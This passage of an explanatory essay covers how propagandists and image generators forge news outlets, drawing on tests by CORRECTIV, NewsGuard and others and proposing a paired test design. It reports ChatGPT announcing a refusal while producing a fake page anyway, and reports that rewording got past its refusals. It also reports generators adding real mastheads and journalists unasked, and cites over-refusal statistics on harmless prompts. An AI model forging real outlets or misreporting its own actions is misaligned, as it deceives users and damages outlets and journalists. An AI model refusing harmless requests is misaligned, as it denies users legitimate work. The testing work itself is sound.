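|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Entire news websites | Yes | Only to pages naming a real reporter |
| Storm-1679 | Logos, and sometimes voices | Yes | Only to clips using a real journalist |
| Storm-1516's local papers | The general look of local news | No, unless a name matched a real paper | No |
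| Investment scams | News layouts and celebrities' faces | Yes | Only to pages or clips using a real journalist |
| Hackers posing as reporters | Reporters' identities | Only if the message used an outlet's name | Yes, if the reporter was real |
| Bogus Bylines | Space in real outlets | No | No |

### DC Weekly before and after AI

Software could imitate a chosen outlet and author before any of these operations existed. In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote news articles to fit a given website, date, author and headline. People rated its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, at 2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy. The study did not show whether a working propagandist would gain anything from using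 such a model.

Wack and colleagues could measure that at DC Weekly because the site changed its methods while they were watching. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and often replaced the source's name with their own. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly left a notice at the end of one rewritten article saying that its views did not necessarily reflect those of Fox News, and in others they left the model's notes on the slant it had been told to adopt.

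The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as it had during its busier period beforehand. They left out two slow months just before the switch; including them would have made the increase look even larger.

They also measured how the topics had changed. A statistical model estimated what share of each article, p, concerned each of 28 topics, and they calculated the article's entropy:

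H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and one that mixes several topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues interpret this as broader coverage, although it mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The change in sources is clearer evidence of broader coverage. GPT-3 could translate Russian reports and add a cynical tone to ordinary American news, so the operators no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their views.

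To test quality, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference between them, though the older articles were slightly more persuasive. Readers found the website equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from an earlier experiment comparing six real propaganda articles with versions by GPT-3. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says 8,221 Americans were surveyed. About 24% of people agreed with an article's main claim without reading anything, compared with 47% after reading the original and 44% after reading GPT-3's version.

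AI therefore gave DC Weekly more articles of about the same quality. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, which would explain part of the increase. Most of the articles were padding to make the site look like a newspaper, while the stories that mattered, such as the one about the yachts, were carefully invented. Before it used AI, the site had published hundreds of articles a week by copying, so AI improved a method that already worked.

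Nobody measured whether more people read the site as a result, so it is hard to estimate u, the share of harm that an assistant adds in the earlier calculation, from these figures. If harm rose in proportion to output, AI would account for 58% of the harm, because it accounts for 1.4 of every 2.4 articles. If the site's audience stayed the same, AI's share of the harm could be close to zero.

### Whether supply matters

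Sceptics expect the lower figure. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. People's attention is limited, and although false stories are already free and plentiful, the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions reads most of them and can easily find more.

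They are not worried about quality either. Photoshop has let forgers make convincing pictures for decades, yet fact-checkers still deal more often with real pictures in a false context or with crude edits. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Getting a fake in front of people also still takes money and effort. In Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo likewise called distribution the main challenge for the operations OpenAI had caught. Simon and Altay have since made the same case about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

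Bogus Bylines is the most direct reply, because AI helped with distribution in that case. The operators wanted an editor to accept the article, and the publication then supplied the readers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that ChatGPT had helped the Iranians write text that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. The sceptics can answer that most of the outlets were small and that nobody has shown that readers changed their minds.

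Another reply is that AI could disguise repetition. If people believe what they have seen before, a propagandist gains by repeating a claim, but identical posts are easy to recognise as a campaign. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether AI could reword one message many times so that it seems to come from many people. If it could, and the copies reached people, more supply could increase belief even if demand stayed the same.

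AI may matter more for lowering the cost of propaganda than for making fakes more convincing. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make political content or defend against it. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes obscures a wider use of AI for persuasion and distortion, where the main gain is efficiency. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week. If AI lets a smaller group do the same work, that group can spend the savings on advertisements or sell its services to clients who couldn't have afforded them before.

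The sceptics' argument hardly applies to fraud, which doesn't need a mass audience. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that exaggerated fears about misinformation could overshadow other problems, including identity theft and scams. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media.

### Damage to outlets and to genuine reports

A fake can hurt the outlet even when few people believe it. The BBC has to investigate, publish a denial and answer readers, then do it again when the clip returns four years later. Denials do help. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which correcting a misleading AI-written article reduced its influence on readers' reasoning. Only a correction combined with an advance warning removed the influence completely,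 and outlets can seldom warn people about a particular fake before it appears.

If readers can't tell real BBC messages from false ones, as the WhatsApp experiment suggests, they may eventually stop relying on the BBC's name. A 2020 study by Vaccari and Chadwick found some evidence of this kind of damage. They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain participants had less trust in news on social media. Lower trust could make people slower to react when the BBC reports a real dam failure.

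Politicians can exploit the same doubt by dismissing true reports as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that there is limited evidence for it, but think partisanship and existing trust in the politician matter more than the technology.

Invented journalists may harm real ones. An editor who has published Ervin B. Hoskins has good reason to ask the next unknown freelancer for a video call and published work. A new writer in Tehran who has no published work and can't safely show their face would struggle to provide either.

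## What assistants do when asked for fake news pages

The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines needed ChatGPT only to polish drafts and write to editors, but Request D requires an assistant to draw a counterfeit page. Since late 2025, several newsrooms and research groups have tested whether assistants will do that or something similar, and most of the assistants complied. The testers asked almost only for falsehoods, though, so their results don't show how often assistants refuse honest requests.

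### CORRECTIV's fake Tagesschau posts

In August 2026, CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, published a comparison of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Its reporters asked each chatbot for social media graphics based on eight false claims and designed to look like the work of real outlets. According to Schäfer's *Fake News*, the claims included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, the overthrow of the government, a Russian declaration of war, and falsehoods about vaccines, climate change and election fraud.

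The reporters focused on Tagesschau because they had already found forged Tagesschau posts in circulation. One from late July, apparently made with ChatGPT, was an invented report of a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade. The reporters also made a few spot checks with other outlets, including Bild, Der Spiegel, the New York Times, the BBC and CORRECTIV itself.

ChatGPT produced most of the fakes immediately. When it declined, simply rewording the request usually worked. Its fakes were the most convincing, and some were hard to tell from the real thing. In one run, it drew a Tagesschau article in a browser window on a Mac desktop and said this made the picture look even more like a real screenshot. In another, it wrote a refusal but produced the graphic anyway.

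Gemini complied more directly than ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck, but errors in the lettering made some of its fakes recognizable. Copilot imitated Tagesschau and always added a small "AI-Generated" label. Meta AI produced a result in only one case, and it left out the false claim.

At the end of August, the Swiss news site Watson reported a similar result for Swiss outlets. Sommerhalder (2026) reports in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* that fake posts attributed to existing Swiss media took only seconds to make, and that the main security gaps were in ChatGPT. The weakness CORRECTIV found is therefore less likely to be specific to Tagesschau.

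### Real mastheads that nobody requested

NewsGuard tested one system, ChatGPT Images 2.6, and published the results on December 4, 2026. It used 18 false claims about European politicians that were already circulating and that fact-checkers had debunked, six each for France, Germany and Italy. For each claim, it asked for a realistic newspaper page in English and another in the country's language. *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste* (Tremolada, 2026) reports that ChatGPT made 33 of the 36 pages. It made all 12 for Italy, 11 for Germany and 10 for France.

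None of the prompts named a newspaper, yet all 33 pages imitated a real outlet. La Repubblica appeared eight times, Le Figaro seven and the Süddeutsche Zeitung six. Sixteen pages had the names of real journalists. In a story on a fake Repubblica front page, the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, announced the closure of American military bases in Europe. The bylines were those of Stefano Folli and Paolo Mastrolilli, who both write for the paper. Some pages also had made-up advertisements for real companies, such as the insurer Allianz.

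Two fake pages, one imitating the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the other The Wall Street Journal, repeated a false claim that the German politician Lars Klingbeil had visited Jeffrey Epstein's private island. *Klingbeil und Epstein* (Wannenmacher, 2026) compares the fake Journal, dated January 26, 2026, with that day's real front page, which had a large photograph of a snowy street in Nashville. ChatGPT warned the user not to share the page as a real report, but the warning appeared only in the chat below the picture.

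ChatGPT's 92% compliance rate is far above the 1% rate of unsafe images that OpenAI reported for the previous version, Images 2.5, but OpenAI's figure didn't measure imitations of news outlets separately. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI about its findings, the company said that its rules forbid deception and impersonation and that it acts on violations it finds.

Google's generator also added real people without being asked. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard two weeks after its release, using 30 false claims across six categories, including health, American politics and major brands. It made an image for every claim on the first attempt. One prompt asked for an MSNBC broadcast reporting an invented Israeli threat to assassinate two American commentators. The prompt didn't mention a presenter,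 but the image showed Nicolle Wallace, a real MSNBC anchor.

Several of the other images were also fake broadcasts, including a CNN report that a study had proved vaccines cause autism. But many didn't imitate news, such as one of a flight attendant removing a passenger for wearing a political hat. The score of 30 out of 30 is therefore a rate for misleading images in general, not for fake news pages.

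When NewsGuard gave the generator a prompt about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that left out the chief executive's name, the generator supplied it. According to Chomnalez and Rubinson, it had apparently searched for extra details to make the image more realistic. Looking up a real name is useful when a user wants an accurate diagram or photo caption, but in a false news report it brings in a person the user hadn't thought of impersonating.

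The choice of mastheads probably has a simpler cause, which is that image generators learn what newspapers look like from pictures of newspapers, most of them real. A "realistic" Italian front page will then tend to look like La Repubblica unless something steers the generator towards an invented name. This is an inference, but it would explain why the three papers that appear most often, all nationally known, account for 21 of the 33 pages.

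Unrequested mastheads also cause problems for honest users. Suppose the county planner asks for a realistic front page about a dam failure, names no paper, and expects an invented one. The assistant might produce a forgery of a real newspaper, with a real reporter's name under the headline, and a planner who didn't recognise the name could distribute it during the exercise. The permission and purpose views both assume that the user chose to borrow an outlet's name. Here the assistant made that choice, though an invented name would serve the planner just as well.

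### Election images from spring to autumn

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tests election images rather than news pages, but its work shows how assistants have changed over time. In October 2026 it repeated the disinformation tests it had run on six image generators that spring. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. As the title suggests, the wider trend was toward greater willingness to create fake images. Developers had about half a year to respond to the first results, so publishing a weakness evidently doesn't ensure that they fix it.

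Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT usa i cartoon per limitare i deepfake AI sulle elezioni* reports that ChatGPT uses cartoons to limit election deepfakes. This puts the fourth view into practice, since the user still gets a picture but can't easily pass it off as a photograph. Cartoons would do less to prevent a fake front page, where the forgery is mostly in the type. Election images also remained easy to get. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time.

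An assistant's rank can also change with the subject of the test. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all 15. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift and had few restrictions on images of public figures such as the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper. ChatGPT allowed about half, while OpenAI's Sora refused to depict anyone who hadn't opted in.

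Meta AI was among the most permissive systems in the Tow Center's test but the strictest in CORRECTIV's, ten months later. Meta may have tightened its rules between the two tests, or it may protect news brands more strictly than people's faces. CORRECTIV warned that different prompts or outlets could produce different results and that its test was not an overall verdict on the four chatbots.

### How a refusal and a picture can appear together

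OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT could decline a request and fulfil it in the same answer. The most likely explanation is that separate steps produce the text and the picture. The chat model sends instructions to an image generator and also writes the text the user reads. If the two steps aren't coordinated, the model can write a refusal while the generator is working on a picture the model has already requested. The late warning under the fake Wall Street Journal is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

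Text and image systems are also built for different purposes. *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a Brennan Center study in which chatbots rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, though they often got details wrong, while image generators made convincing election fakes. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, so a chatbot asked about a stolen election corrects the claim. An image generator asked for a picture of a headline only has to show how the headline would look.

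If an image tool refused to draw any false headline, it would also block jokes such as "Mayor bans Mondays". It would have to distinguish harmful falsehoods from jokes, which is much harder than recognising nudity or blood. A filter trained on pictures of violence would find nothing to flag in a page of type about a chancellor's resignation. Without searching the news, a system also can't determine whether the chancellor resigned this morning. This limitation is a weaker excuse for NewsGuard's 18 claims, because fact-checkers had already debunked them all and a search could have found their work.

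Some inconsistency is deliberate. When CJR asked why ChatGPT allowed public figures that Sora blocked, OpenAI pointed to its statement that very realistic video and audio raise particular concerns about likeness and deception. A developer could likewise allow a fake front page as a still image but block a fake broadcast. When an assistant says it is refusing and then produces the picture anyway, the inconsistency is probably unintended.

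### Why some outlets are better protected

In CORRECTIV's test, ChatGPT readily imitated Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV, but its safeguards held for the New York Times and the BBC. Gemini faked those two as well, so their mastheads can be copied. OpenAI told CORRECTIV only that it keeps improving its safeguards and that deception breaks its rules, so any explanation of why ChatGPT treated the outlets differently is an inference.

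ChatGPT may check requests against a list of protected names. A company drawing up such a list would probably start with the outlets its staff know best, or those most likely to sue, and the Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023. Small local papers would presumably come last. Checking prompts for listed names would also help to explain the fake Wall Street Journal in December, because NewsGuard's prompt didn't name the Journal.

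Language is another possible cause. A model may refuse less reliably in German if most of the examples that teach it to refuse are in English. But language probably isn't the whole explanation, because ChatGPT turned down only three of NewsGuard's 36 requests. Half of the requests were in English, so it must have fulfilled at least 15 of those 18.

It could also be partly luck. Image generators give different results when the same request is repeated, and CORRECTIV tried the Times and the BBC only in spot checks. A system that refuses half the time will refuse three requests in a row about one time in eight, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the outlet was fully protected.

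The cause matters for the four requests. A safeguard that reacts to the name "New York Times" would wrongly block the joke about Mondays in request B and wrongly allow a false report, under Tagesschau's name, that a chancellor has resigned.

### What the counts can and can't show

The samples are small. If NewsGuard's 36 requests were a random sample of all such requests, a 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's compliance rate would run from about 78% to 97%. The real uncertainty is greater because NewsGuard used each claim twice, and two requests about the same claim are likely to get the same response. The difference between France's 10 and Italy's 12 could easily be due to chance. Nano Banana Pro complied with all 30 requests, but a generator that refused one request in ten would still do that about 4% of the time.

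For the 2025 test, NewsGuard chose falsehoods that had spread in the previous two months and that a picture could plausibly support. In February 2026 it asked three image generators for pictures of Epstein with five politicians, after a surge of such fakes on social media, according to AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026). These claims suit a test of whether assistants would help with hoaxes people already tell, but the results are a poor guide to how assistants treat ordinary requests involving newspapers, most of which probably have nothing to do with such hoaxes.

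NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI companies services for making their products safer, and sells brands a service that tracks false claims about them. Zazoom's *Arriva in Italia NewsGuard AI il chatbot per le notizie* (2026) reports that in September NewsGuard also announced its own news chatbot for Italy, France, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom. The claims in its December test of ChatGPT came from three of those countries. CORRECTIV has a different interest, because its name was among those ChatGPT forged. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and anyone can inspect the published images. They are more likely to affect which questions the testers ask, because a company that sells protection from falsehoods has little reason to measure how often assistants are too cautious with jokes.

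None of the tests measured how many people were deceived. Tremolada points out that the 92% is the share of 36 requests that the generator carried out, and that it would take another test to find out how many people would believe or share the pages. The tests also don't show how much capability the tools add, because that would require a comparison with what a forger can do in a photo editor.

### Whether assistants refuse harmless pages

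CORRECTIV and NewsGuard included no parodies, drills or other honest requests in these tests, so an assistant that refused everything involving a newspaper would have scored perfectly. Meta AI came close to a perfect score in CORRECTIV's test, but the result doesn't show whether it recognised the false claims or would also have refused an honest request such as the joke about Mondays.

Research on other kinds of request suggests that assistants do refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, now a very old model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Among the 32 models compared,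 those that rejected more toxic prompts usually also rejected more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues built OVERT (2025), a benchmark for image generators, from 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones. They found over-refusal across many categories. OpenAI's figures for its GPT-4o image generator fit the same pattern, with over-refusal more than doubling when the chat model could refuse requests. Safe-completion training may since have weakened the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, at least for text.

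These benchmarks don't focus on imitations of news outlets, so they don't give a refusal rate for request B. ChatGPT Images 2.6 probably refuses few harmless front pages, given how many harmful ones it made. The danger is that a developer embarrassed by the 92% will block newspapers altogether, and that this will count as a complete success on the next test.

### A test that would measure both errors

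A better test would send pairs of requests for a front page of the same newspaper, identical except for the claim in the headline. One headline would be harmless, such as the ban on Mondays, and the other would be a believable falsehood that could hurt someone, such as a named bank stopping withdrawals.

An assistant can make both pages, refuse both, or make one and refuse the other. Only the pairs it splits show whether it can tell the claims apart:

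discernment = share of pairs split correctly − share split the wrong way

Discernment equals 1 minus the share of harmful pages an assistant makes, minus the share of harmless pages it refuses. Suppose an assistant is given 100 pairs of requests, each with one harmful page and one harmless page. It makes both pages in 50 pairs, refuses both in 20, makes only the harmless page in 25, and makes only the harmful page in five. It has made 55% of the harmful pages and refused 25% of the harmless ones, so its discernment is 0.2. An assistant that makes every page or refuses every page scores zero. One that makes 92% of the harmful pages can't score above 0.08, even if it never refuses a harmless page.

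Testers should publish the two error rates alongside the score, because a false bank report can do far more damage than a lost joke. They would also need a way to count altered pages. Two groups could judge each page without knowing which assistant made it, one deciding whether a regular reader could mistake it for the outlet's own work and the other whether an honest user could still use it. A bank page from an invented broadcaster would pass both checks, while a Mondays page with its joke label spread across the headline might fail the second.

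Repeating each pair under an invented masthead would help to show what sets off a refusal.

| Pages the assistant refuses | Likely trigger |
|---|---|
| Both claims, but only under the real masthead | The outlet's name or logo |
| The harmful claim, under either masthead | The claim |
| The harmful claim, but only under the real masthead | The combination |
| Both claims, under either masthead | News pages in general |

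To separate the effect of the outlet from that of the language, testers could request every page in both English and German. If the assistant still avoided forging BBC pages in German but forged Tagesschau pages in English, language couldn't be the main cause. Some prompts should leave the newspaper unnamed so testers can see whether the assistant picks a real one. Others should add that the page is for a drill, which would show how much an unverified explanation changes the answer.

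Combining ten outlets with ten pairs of claims would give 100 pairs of requests. Running each request five times, to allow for variation, would take 1,000 requests per assistant in one language and 2,000 in two, not counting requests with invented mastheads. If the 100 pairs were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but the true margin would be wider because the pairs share outlets and claims. The outlets should include both small local papers and famous ones, and someone with no commercial interest in the results should choose the claims before seeing any of them.

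The researchers could then show readers the finished pages, mixed with genuine front pages, to find out which ones people believe. They would have to tell participants afterwards which pages were fake and keep unmarked copies off the internet. NewsGuard stamped a diagonal label across the fakes it published to keep people from mistaking them for real pages.
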